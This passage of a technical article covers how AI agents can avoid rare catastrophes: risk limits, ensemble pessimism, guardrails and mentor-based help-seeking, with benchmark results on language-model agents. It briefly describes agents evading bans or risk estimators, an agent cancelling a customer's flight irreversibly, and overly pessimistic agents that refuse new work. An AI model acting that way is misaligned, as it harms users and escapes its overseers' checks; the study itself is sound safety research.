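If ε is 1, the reward for one perfect step, then H is 11 steps for δ = 1% and 101 steps for δ = 0.01%. A model that leaves out a catastrophe with a 1 in 10,000 chance at some step has an error of at least 0.01%, so the guarantee doesn't apply to it beyond about 100 steps.

Calibration does not prevent the problem either. In *Winner's Curse Drives False Promises in Data-Driven Decisions*, Bastani, Bastani and McLaughlin (2026) simulated a scheme that assigns refugees to cities where they are likely to find work, designed so that no assignment policy could beat a random one. But when they used a predictive model to evaluate the optimised assignments, the estimated employment gains were about 60%.

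They also prove that false gains can arise even when the model is accurate and calibrated on past data and a separate model, trained on different data, evaluates the decisions. Methods that stop a model from fitting noise can push its estimates towards zero where data are scarce. Both models then have the same bias, and optimised decisions may rely heavily on the cases it affects. In a risk estimator, a bias towards zero would make the least familiar actions look safest.

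The simulation does not show that real refugee matching fails. After Bastani and colleagues shared their criticism, the developers of one matching algorithm found gains using a method that does not rely on such a model.

### Capital and limits on tail risk

European rules require an insurer to hold enough capital to survive a 1-in-200-year loss, and risk-loaded premiums help to pay for that capital. The equivalent for an agent is a limit on the estimated chance of catastrophe, or on the CVaR (the average loss in the worst cases), set low enough to allow for error in the estimate.

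Suppose the designers will accept a risk of at most 1 in 100,000 per action, but each of the 100 available actions has a true risk of 1 in 10,000, so the agent should take none of them. If the risk estimates typically err by half an order of magnitude, there is a 90% chance that at least one action will appear to meet the limit. Making the limit ten times stricter, at 1 in a million, reduces that chance to 0.3%.

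This margin also rejects acceptable actions. One with a true risk of 1 in 100,000 would pass the stricter limit only about 2% of the time. The margin also fails if the designers underestimate the errors. If the standard deviation is actually one order of magnitude, the chance that a dangerous action passes returns to 90%.

A limit on a quantile also ignores the size of losses beyond that quantile. An agent with a limit on the 200-year loss could accept enormous losses as long as they happened in fewer than 0.5% of years. A CVaR limit would count those losses, but the Lloyd's Market Association warns that CVaR depends on the far tail, where models are always fairly weak.

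Insurers face a similar trade-off between caution and usefulness. According to *Catastrophe insurance decision making when the science is uncertain*, overpricing makes cover unaffordable for the people who most need it, while underpricing could cause the industry to collapse. But insurers can use capital to pay for a loss after it happens, whereas a limit on an agent's risk is useless after a fatal crash.

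### Blended models and the worst of an ensemble

Insurers blend rival models so that they do not depend on one model's errors. Blending can dilute a correct warning. If four models put the chance of ruin at 1 in a million and a fifth puts it at 1 in 100, the average is about 1 in 500. A more cautious rule is to use the highest estimate.

Suppose five networks estimate the risk of each of the 100 actions, with independent errors of half an order of magnitude, and the agent uses the highest estimate for each action. The action that looks safest will then appear only about 1.5 times safer than it is, instead of 18 times with a single network. This takes five times as much computation and makes the agent more cautious in general, because a typical action will look nearly four times as dangerous as it is.

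The benefit shrinks if the networks share errors. If half the variance in their errors is common to all five, the factor rises from 1.5 to about 4. If their errors are identical, it returns to 18. Networks may well share errors, since the five weather models trained without strong cyclones all predicted that Hurricane Lee would be far weaker than it was.

Several training methods use ensembles this way. The survey *World Models* (2026) describes one called MOPO, which trains an agent on simulated steps and replaces the reward at each step with

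reward − λ × uncertainty.

The method estimates uncertainty from the disagreement between world models in an ensemble, and λ sets the strength of the penalty. A mistake that all the models share creates no disagreement, so it doesn't increase the penalty. Plan2Explore instead rewards disagreement, so that the agent explores where it has most to learn. This is useful in a simulator but dangerous where mistakes are irreversible.

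*Provably avoiding over-optimization in Direct Preference Optimization without knowing the data distribution* (2026) applies the worst-case rule to language models, scoring each answer by the lowest reward that any member of an ensemble gives it. *Long-Horizon Model-Based Offline Reinforcement Learning Without Explicit Conservatism* (2025) shows how several kinds of cautious methods relate to one framework, in which the agent plans for the worst of a set of plausible environments.

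### A guarantee for pessimistic agents

Cohen and Hutter (2020), in *Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism*, prove what such pessimism can achieve in an idealised agent. The agent starts with a list of possible world models and a prior probability for each, which it updates by Bayes' rule. At each step, it does the following:

1. It ranks the models from most to least probable.
2. It keeps models from the top of the list until their total probability exceeds β, such as 95%.
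3. It chooses the policy π with the highest worst-case value, which is the minimum of V(π, ν) over every model ν it has kept.

Here V(π, ν) is the expected discounted reward of policy π if model ν is true.

Let E be an event that has never happened, such as a robot driving into a river. A "doom" model matches the true world until E happens, then predicts zero reward for ever. Until E happens, any evidence against the doom model is equally evidence against the true one. As long as the agent keeps the doom model, any action that would cause E has a worst-case value of zero. The agent will choose something else, or defer to a mentor if every option has a worst-case value of zero.

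The probability that the agent itself ever causes E for the first time is therefore at most

(1 − β)/w,

where w is the prior probability of the doom model. If w is one in a million, keeping this probability below 1% requires β to be at least 0.99999999.

Nobody has to define E or know that it is dangerous, so the guarantee can cover a kind of catastrophe missing from all the agent's data. An ensemble of neural networks has no such guarantee, because nothing ensures that any of the networks will predict disaster. But the proof requires the true world to be on the agent's list, and the calculation is feasible only with very simple sets of models. The theorem also covers only the agent's actions, so it would not prevent a brake fault during an ordinary trip.

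### Caution that stops the agent

The same argument applies to harmless events that have never happened, so a very pessimistic agent may refuse to do anything new. Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2024) tested this trade-off in *Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?* with a *guardrail*, a filter that blocks an agent's riskier actions. The guardrail calculates the chance of harm under each sufficiently plausible theory of the world and uses the highest. A number α sets how plausible a theory must be. If α is less than δ times the prior probability of the true theory, the guardrail has at least a 1 − δ chance of never understating the risk.

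In the test, an agent chose among ten actions for up to 25 steps, and any reward above a certain level caused an explosion that ended the run. With α close to 0, the guardrail blocked almost everything, so explosions were rare but the agent earned little reward. With α close to 1, the guardrail rarely blocked anything, and explosions were frequent. At that setting, it usually underestimated the danger of actions that had a 50% chance of causing an explosion.

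Even a guardrail that knew the true probabilities allowed many explosions when the limit was 10% per action, because a 10% risk at each of 25 steps gives a 93% chance of at least one explosion. Lowering the limit helps only if stopping is safe, and a car that stops in the fast lane of a motorway may cause the crash that stopping was meant to prevent. Bengio and colleagues also leave open how to prevent the agent from learning to find loopholes in the risk estimator.

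### Exclusions and forbidden actions

Insurers exclude some causes of loss, such as war, from many policies instead of pricing them. Designers can similarly forbid an agent certain actions, as the shield described earlier does. Such a ban does not depend on a risk estimate, so the agent cannot get around it by finding an error in one.

When an insurer excludes a risk, customers must bear those losses themselves. Similarly, banning an action prevents an agent from doing some useful work. A language model that is not allowed to delete files, for example, cannot clear a full disk. A ban also fails if the agent can get the same result another way, such as by overwriting the files with blank ones.

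Forbidding the result instead of the action would prevent that workaround, but it requires a reliable way to detect the result. Bengio and colleagues point out that an agent might reach a state in which harm occurs but the system does not record it. Neither kind of ban covers a danger that nobody thought to list.

### Concentration and many copies of one agent

An insurer that covers too many houses in one city could lose more than its capital in a single storm, so insurers limit the total value they cover in each area. These limits require them to turn away profitable business, and they fail if one event can damage several areas that the insurer treated as separate.

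Running many copies of an agent can create a similar concentration. Suppose 1,000 delivery robots each have a 1 in 10,000 chance of a serious failure on any day, so the fleet averages one failure every ten days. If the failures are independent, the chance of ten or more on the same day is less than one in a quadrillion. If every failure instead comes from a flaw in their shared software that disables all 1,000 at once, the average is the same, but the whole fleet fails about once every 27 years. Testing one robot cannot distinguish these cases, because its failure rate is the same in both.

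A company can limit the number of robots that run the same version. If it gives an update to 50 robots first, a flaw can affect at most those 50 during the trial. But the other 950 must wait for any improvement, including safety fixes.

Running different versions gives less protection if they share training data or a risk estimator. Insurers that rely on the same catastrophe model have a similar weakness, which Heinrich, Sabuco and Farmer (2019) studied by simulating an insurance industry. A gradual release also fails if the conditions that trigger a flaw do not occur during the trial. If the 50 robots run the update safely all summer and the company then installs it on the rest, a flaw that appears only on ice could disable the whole fleet on the first icy morning.

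## Asking for help in unfamiliar situations

A delivery robot that has worked only in summer could recognise that ice is new to it and ask a *mentor*, a person or system that can tell it what to do. It would not have to estimate the probability of a catastrophe from data that contain none. In theory, an agent that asks for help in this way can become nearly as safe as its mentor while asking less and less often. But this works only if the mentor's behaviour is simple enough to learn and advice for one situation also works in similar ones. In tests, agents based on language models have often failed to recognise when to ask.

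### Measuring safety against a mentor

In their 2024 paper, Plaut and colleagues consider an agent that faces T situations, one after another. In each situation x, it either acts or asks the mentor, who shows what they would do. The payoff μ(x, y) is the probability that action y causes no catastrophe in situation x, given that none has happened so far. Multiplying the payoffs of all T steps gives the chance of getting through them without a catastrophe. The agent's regret is

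R = ∏ μ(xₜ, mentor's action) − ∏ μ(xₜ, agent's action).

If the mentor would have a 99.9% chance of avoiding catastrophe and the agent has a 95% chance, the regret is 4.9 percentage points. The agent never observes these payoffs, because in reality people can see whether a catastrophe happened but not how likely it was. It learns only from the mentor's answers.

The agent's total regret and the share of steps on which it asks for help should both shrink to zero as T grows. The number of questions may keep growing, as long as it grows more slowly than T.

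To learn anything about situations in which it has not asked, the agent needs some link between situations. The paper assumes *local generalization*:

|μ(x, m(x)) − μ(x, m(x′))| ≤ L × (distance between x and x′),

where m(x) is the mentor's action in situation x. If L is 1 and two situations are 0.001 apart, using the advice for one in the other changes the chance of avoiding catastrophe by at most 0.1 percentage points.

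### Why an agent may have to keep asking

Plaut and colleagues prove that, even with local generalization and a perfectly safe mentor, an agent's chance of causing a catastrophe can approach 100% as the time horizon T grows if its rate of asking for help falls to zero.

The proof places situations at random on a line from 0 to 1 and cuts the line into equal sections. A separate coin toss for each section decides which of two actions is safe there, so an answer in one section doesn't help the agent in the next. The wrong action is most dangerous in the middle of a section and harmless at its edges, which keeps the payoffs consistent with local generalization.

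Suppose T is a million, L is 1, the line has 10,000 sections and the agent asks 100 questions. The agent has to guess in at least 9,900 sections, and it guesses wrong about half the time. Each wrong action carries an average risk of only 1 in 40,000, but the agent takes about 495,000 of them. The chance of avoiding catastrophe is about e^(−12.4), or 1 in 240,000.

The proof uses a number of sections between the number of questions and T, because either extreme would fail. With only 100 sections, the agent could ask once in each. With a million, each wrong action would do so little harm that an agent that was always wrong would still have at least a 61% chance of avoiding catastrophe.

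This is a worst case, and few real mentors follow 10,000 unrelated rules.

### An algorithm that asks less and less often

The positive result assumes that the mentor's policy belongs to a known class that is simple enough to learn. One measure of simplicity is the *VC dimension*, the largest number of situations for which the class contains every possible pattern of actions. It is 1 for rules of the form "cross if the ice is thicker than some limit", because no such rule crosses thin ice but waits at thicker ice. A finite VC dimension is enough if the situations are not too concentrated in any small region. If the class also has a finite *Littlestone dimension*, which is a stricter condition, the result holds even when an adversary chooses the situations.

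The agent starts with a finite list of policies that approximates the class and gives each an equal weight. At each step it does the following:

1. With a small probability, it asks the mentor, whatever the situation. It then lowers the weight of every policy that disagrees with the answer.
2. Otherwise it draws a policy at random, favouring those with high weights, and notes the action that the policy proposes.
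3. It looks through its stored answers for the nearest situation in which the mentor took that same action.
4. If that situation is more than a distance r away, it asks the mentor, does what the mentor would do and stores the answer.
5. If not, it takes the proposed action.

Because of the third step, the agent can ask for help even in a familiar place. If the mentor has always waited at a crossing and the drawn policy proposes to cross, the nearest example of crossing may be far enough away that the agent asks.

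The proof limits both the number of mistakes and the cost of each. Let n be the number of dimensions, meaning how many numbers describe a situation. Ignoring constants and logarithms, the first two steps keep the number of disagreements with the mentor to about T × rⁿ. The fourth ensures that each one costs at most L × r, because the mentor took the same action in a situation no further than r away. The regret is therefore at most about

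L × T × rⁿ⁺¹.

Setting r = T^(−2/(2n+1)) makes this L × T^(−1/(2n+1)), which shrinks to zero. The number of questions grows as T^((4n+1)/(4n+2)), more slowly than T. Questions about unfamiliar situations become less frequent because each answer covers the area around it, and a limited space has room for only so many such areas.

The agent needs some form of local generalization. Without it, the mentor might act differently in just one of the 10,000 sections, and a single mistake there could be fatal. An agent that can ask 100 questions would have about a 1% chance of asking about that section, but would enter it about 100 times over a million steps.

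### A robot on icy pavements

Plaut and colleagues give a simpler algorithm for situations on a line. Suppose x measures how icy a pavement is, from 0 to 1. The mentor crosses when x is below 0.62343 and waits otherwise, but the robot does not know this limit. T is a million and L is 1.

The robot divides the line into 10,000 buckets, each 0.0001 long. It asks for help the first time it meets a situation in a bucket, then reuses that answer for later situations in the same bucket. After 100 visits to a bucket, it splits the bucket in half and asks again in any half that contains no earlier answer.

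Only the bucket from 0.6234 to 0.6235 can cause mistakes, because the mentor does the same thing throughout each of the others. Suppose the robot first asks there at x = 0.62342, and the mentor crosses. When x is later 0.62347, the robot crosses although the mentor would wait. This adds a risk of at most 0.0001. After the split, the half from 0.62345 to 0.6235 has no answer, so the robot asks again and learns to wait there. It can still make mistakes in the other half, but each now costs at most 0.00005. The total extra risk is at most

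100 × 0.0001 × (1 + ½ + ¼ + …) = 2%.

The robot asks at most once per bucket, so at most about 30,000 times, or 3% of steps. If it instead plans for a billion steps and starts with a million buckets, it asks on at most 0.3% of steps, and its total extra risk is at most 0.2%. The total risk can be lower over a longer run because the robot asks more questions overall.

Splitting is necessary because the weather could keep x in the one bad bucket. A million mistakes there, each with a 0.0001 chance of causing a catastrophe, would make a catastrophe almost certain.

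An adversary can force an ordinary learner to keep making mistakes about a limit like this one by choosing situations closer and closer to it. The robot can tolerate such mistakes because, under local generalization, the wrong action is nearly harmless close to the limit.

### Actions with lasting effects

The 2024 model covers only the agent's safety. In 2025, Plaut and colleagues extended the result to agents that must also earn reward, in environments where one action can permanently change what is possible later. They compare the agent's total reward with what the mentor would have earned from the same starting point, so if the agent enters a state it cannot leave, all the reward it loses afterwards counts against it.

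They prove that any algorithm that avoids catastrophe in the earlier sense for every suitable payoff function also earns nearly as much reward as the mentor. The proof separates the reward lost by reaching worse states than the mentor would from the reward lost by acting worse than the mentor in the states the agent reaches. Because the agent never sees the payoffs, its guarantee holds for all suitable payoff functions at once, including one that measures how likely each action is to lead to good states. Applying the guarantee to that function limits the loss from reaching worse states. The total loss is at most T + 1 times the bound on the earlier regret, so the average loss per step shrinks to zero.

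The number of questions grows as T^((2n+1)/(2n+2)), which is an improvement but still depends heavily on n. Ignoring constants, an agent would ask for help on about 3% of a million steps if one number described each situation, 53% if ten did and 93% if a hundred did. With ten numbers, the agent would need about 10²² steps to bring the share down to 10%. A single camera image contains thousands of numbers. Plaut and colleagues say the algorithm is not ready for practical use, and suggest that giving the agent a set of examples at the start could greatly reduce the number of questions.

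### Earlier proposals: oracles, advisors and bandits

Alternatively, the agent can get all its help before it acts. *Learning with catastrophes* (Paul Christiano, 2019; first posted in 2016) assumes an oracle that can determine whether a record of observations and actions is catastrophic. The agent can use the oracle in training, even on invented records, but has no time to consult it while acting.

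If the number of questions were unlimited, a simple procedure would work. Before each episode, a program searches every possible environment for one in which the agent would cause a catastrophe, adds the result to the training data with a reward of −1, and repeats until it finds none. This procedure always finishes if the learner is competent. But an environment with just 100 yes-or-no events has about 10³⁰ versions, which is too many to search, so Christiano proposes training a second system to look for catastrophes instead. He warns that this approach has serious problems and would not be enough alone.

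The proposal also assumes that some policy is never catastrophic, whatever the environment does. In a comment, the researcher Rohin Shah objected that no such policy exists if the environment can do anything and the oracle judges only outcomes. The oracle would instead have to judge whether the agent could have known its decision was dangerous, so the method would cover only foreseeable catastrophes.

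In Vanessa Kosoy's work, as in that of Plaut and colleagues, the agent can consult an advisor while acting. According to Plaut and colleagues, the advisor in her 2019 paper takes only safe actions and has some chance of taking the best one. The agent can then approach the best possible reward, even if the advisor usually does worse. But the proof requires a finite number of states, a finite list of hypotheses about the world, and an agent that updates its beliefs by Bayes' rule.

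A related result allows for an advisor who could not prevent the catastrophe alone. For example, a bomb might go off at any moment unless someone enters the right code on a keypad. The advisor can recognise the code but types at random, so the bomb would almost certainly explode before the advisor disarmed it alone. The agent can enter codes from a short list of candidates and let the advisor decide whether to confirm each one, so together they are likely to disarm the bomb. Plaut and colleagues, by contrast, prove only that the agent approaches its mentor's level of safety.

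A *bandit* algorithm repeatedly chooses among a fixed set of options and learns from the results. In a version designed for catastrophes, the learner can at each step either check how dangerous an option is, which earns no reward, or use the option without seeing the result. The more dangerous an option seems, the more often the learner checks it, and it never uses one whose risk is above a set limit. Over T steps, both the lost reward and the number of checks grow no faster than about T^(5/6), however severe the catastrophe. The proof assumes that one option is completely safe and that the learner starts with cautious estimates of how often to check each option, so someone still has to supply rough risk estimates.

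### What the mentor must know

The guarantee for the mentor approach is only as good as the mentor. An agent that perfectly copies an unsafe mentor has zero regret but is as likely as the mentor to cause a catastrophe. Plaut and colleagues suggest that it may be better not to use AI for tasks where no mentor is almost perfectly safe.

A human mentor can know about dangers the agent has never encountered. For example, a driver who understands how tyres lose their grip on deep water could advise a self-driving car in the heaviest rain on record. But a mentor who didn't know that the car's brakes were faulty would tell it to keep driving.

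### What counts as similar

The agent must also recognize when it should ask. Plaut and colleagues give the example of spots on an X-ray. Spots of 3 mm and 3.1 mm look alike, but if the risk of cancer jumped at 3 mm, advice about one could be badly wrong for the other. A suitable measure of similarity would place them far apart. The agent does not need to know how to describe situations this way, but it needs a detector that measures the right distances between them. The proofs assume a perfect detector, and building even a reliable one is a major open problem.

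An agent may not recognize an unfamiliar situation if its description of the situation omits what has changed. For example, a car that describes situations using only its cameras would miss a new brake fault. If the road looks the same as yesterday, the measured distance between the two situations is zero, so the car does not ask for help. The weather models that badly underestimated unfamiliar cyclones also gave no warning.

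The agent also does not need to know L, but anyone estimating the agent's safety does. In the pavement example, an L of 1 limits the extra risk to 2%. If L were 50, the limit would be 100%, which is no guarantee. L describes how quickly danger can rise between similar situations, which is hard to estimate from a record without catastrophes.

### When help arrives too late

The theorems assume that the mentor answers immediately, but real mentors can be busy, especially when many agents meet the same unfamiliar situation at once. In December 2025, a power cut hit nearly a third of San Francisco and turned off traffic lights across the city. According to Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025), its driverless taxis treat a dark signal as a four-way stop but sometimes ask a person to confirm. They crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day, but the requests created a backlog,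 and some cars waited so long for an answer that they added to the congestion.

Philip Koopman, a self-driving safety expert at Carnegie Mellon University, told Fortune (2025) that this seemed to be an "operational management failure" and not a software failure in the cars. According to a commentary from Stanford CIS, a centre for technology law, some of the taxis were blocking one another. Helpers who treat each car separately may struggle to clear such a jam, because some cars may have to move first.

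Suppose a company runs 1,000 cars that each ask one question an hour, and each answer takes a helper one minute. About 17 helpers could keep up if the questions were evenly spaced. If a blackout makes every car ask every five minutes, the company needs 200 helpers. With only 30, the queue grows by about 10,000 questions an hour.

Waymo responded by giving its cars more information about power cuts so they could act more decisively. This should reduce the backlog in the next blackout, but it does not help with an emergency nobody has prepared for. Koopman argues in Insurance Journal's *Waymo’s San Francisco Outage Raises Doubts Over Robotaxi Readiness During Crises* (2025) that regulators should demand proof that the cars would handle an earthquake properly.

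### Do language models know when to ask?

*HiL-Bench (Human-in-Loop Benchmark)* (Trinh, Elfeki and colleagues, 2026) tested this with 300 programming and database tasks. Each task left out or obscured three to five essential details, such as how long a "quick pit stop" lasts. The agent could ask a simulated colleague, who supplied a detail only when asked about it. The table shows the share of tasks solved in at least one of three attempts and the share of missing details the agent obtained by asking.

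| Model | Database tasks solved, full information | Database tasks solved, had to ask | Details obtained | Programming tasks solved, full information | Programming tasks solved, had to ask | Details obtained |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.3-Codex | 86% | 5% | 14% | 67% | 2% | 24% |
| GPT-5.4 | 86% | 17% | 23% | 67% | 1% | 27% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 89% | 35% | 59% | 85% | 5% | 36% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 91% | 39% | 61% | 69% | 9% | 35% |

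The share of tasks solved understates how well the models asked for missing details, because solving a task required every one. An agent with an independent 61% chance of obtaining each of four details gets all four only 14% of the time. Still, the models missed most of the gaps in the programming tasks, and only 26% to 57% of their questions were relevant.

Many gaps became apparent only after work had begun. Claude Opus 4.6 obtained 61% of the details when it could explore the database, but 11% when it could only read the task description. An agent therefore can't ask all its questions at the start, and must avoid irreversible steps while it is still finding out what it doesn't know.

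Agents often fail to stop or ask for help when they should. *AgentAbstain* (Liu, Zhang et al., 2026) tested 17 models on 263 pairs of almost identical tasks in simulated environments, with both the tasks and the environments generated by a program. In each pair, the agent should complete one task and refuse or ask for clarification in the other. The best model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, got both tasks right in 59.5% of pairs, and 13 models scored below 50%. Choosing at random whether to act would score at most 25%. Some agents cancelled a customer's flight before finding that they could not book the replacement. They reported the problem correctly, but by then the customer had no flight.

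Both tests predate today's leading models, but greater general ability may not fix the problem, because Liu and colleagues found that knowing when not to act was largely independent of skill at completing tasks. Training models directly to ask seems more promising. Trinh and colleagues rewarded a 32-billion-parameter model for asking relevant questions that covered the gaps, and it asked better questions and solved more tasks. The improvement carried over between programming and database work, which suggests that the model learned something general about recognising gaps. However, most errors in these tests were recoverable, and neither test measured how often an agent asks before a rare disaster.

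Agents can also decide when to ask for help by estimating their own chance of success. *Knowing When to Ask for Help* (2026) describes a rule where a weaker model hands a task to a stronger one when the expected benefit exceeds the cost. The rule's guarantee depends on how well calibrated the weaker model's confidence is, and the paper leaves open whether current language models are calibrated enough.

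For ordinary errors, developers can check whether an agent's estimates of its chance of failure are calibrated. If a failure is 100 times as bad as asking a question and the helper never fails, the agent should ask whenever its chance of failure is above 1%, and a few thousand tasks would show whether its estimates near 1% are right. If a failure is a million times as bad, the agent should ask whenever the chance is above one in a million. It then needs accurate estimates of very small probabilities, which asking for help was meant to make unnecessary.
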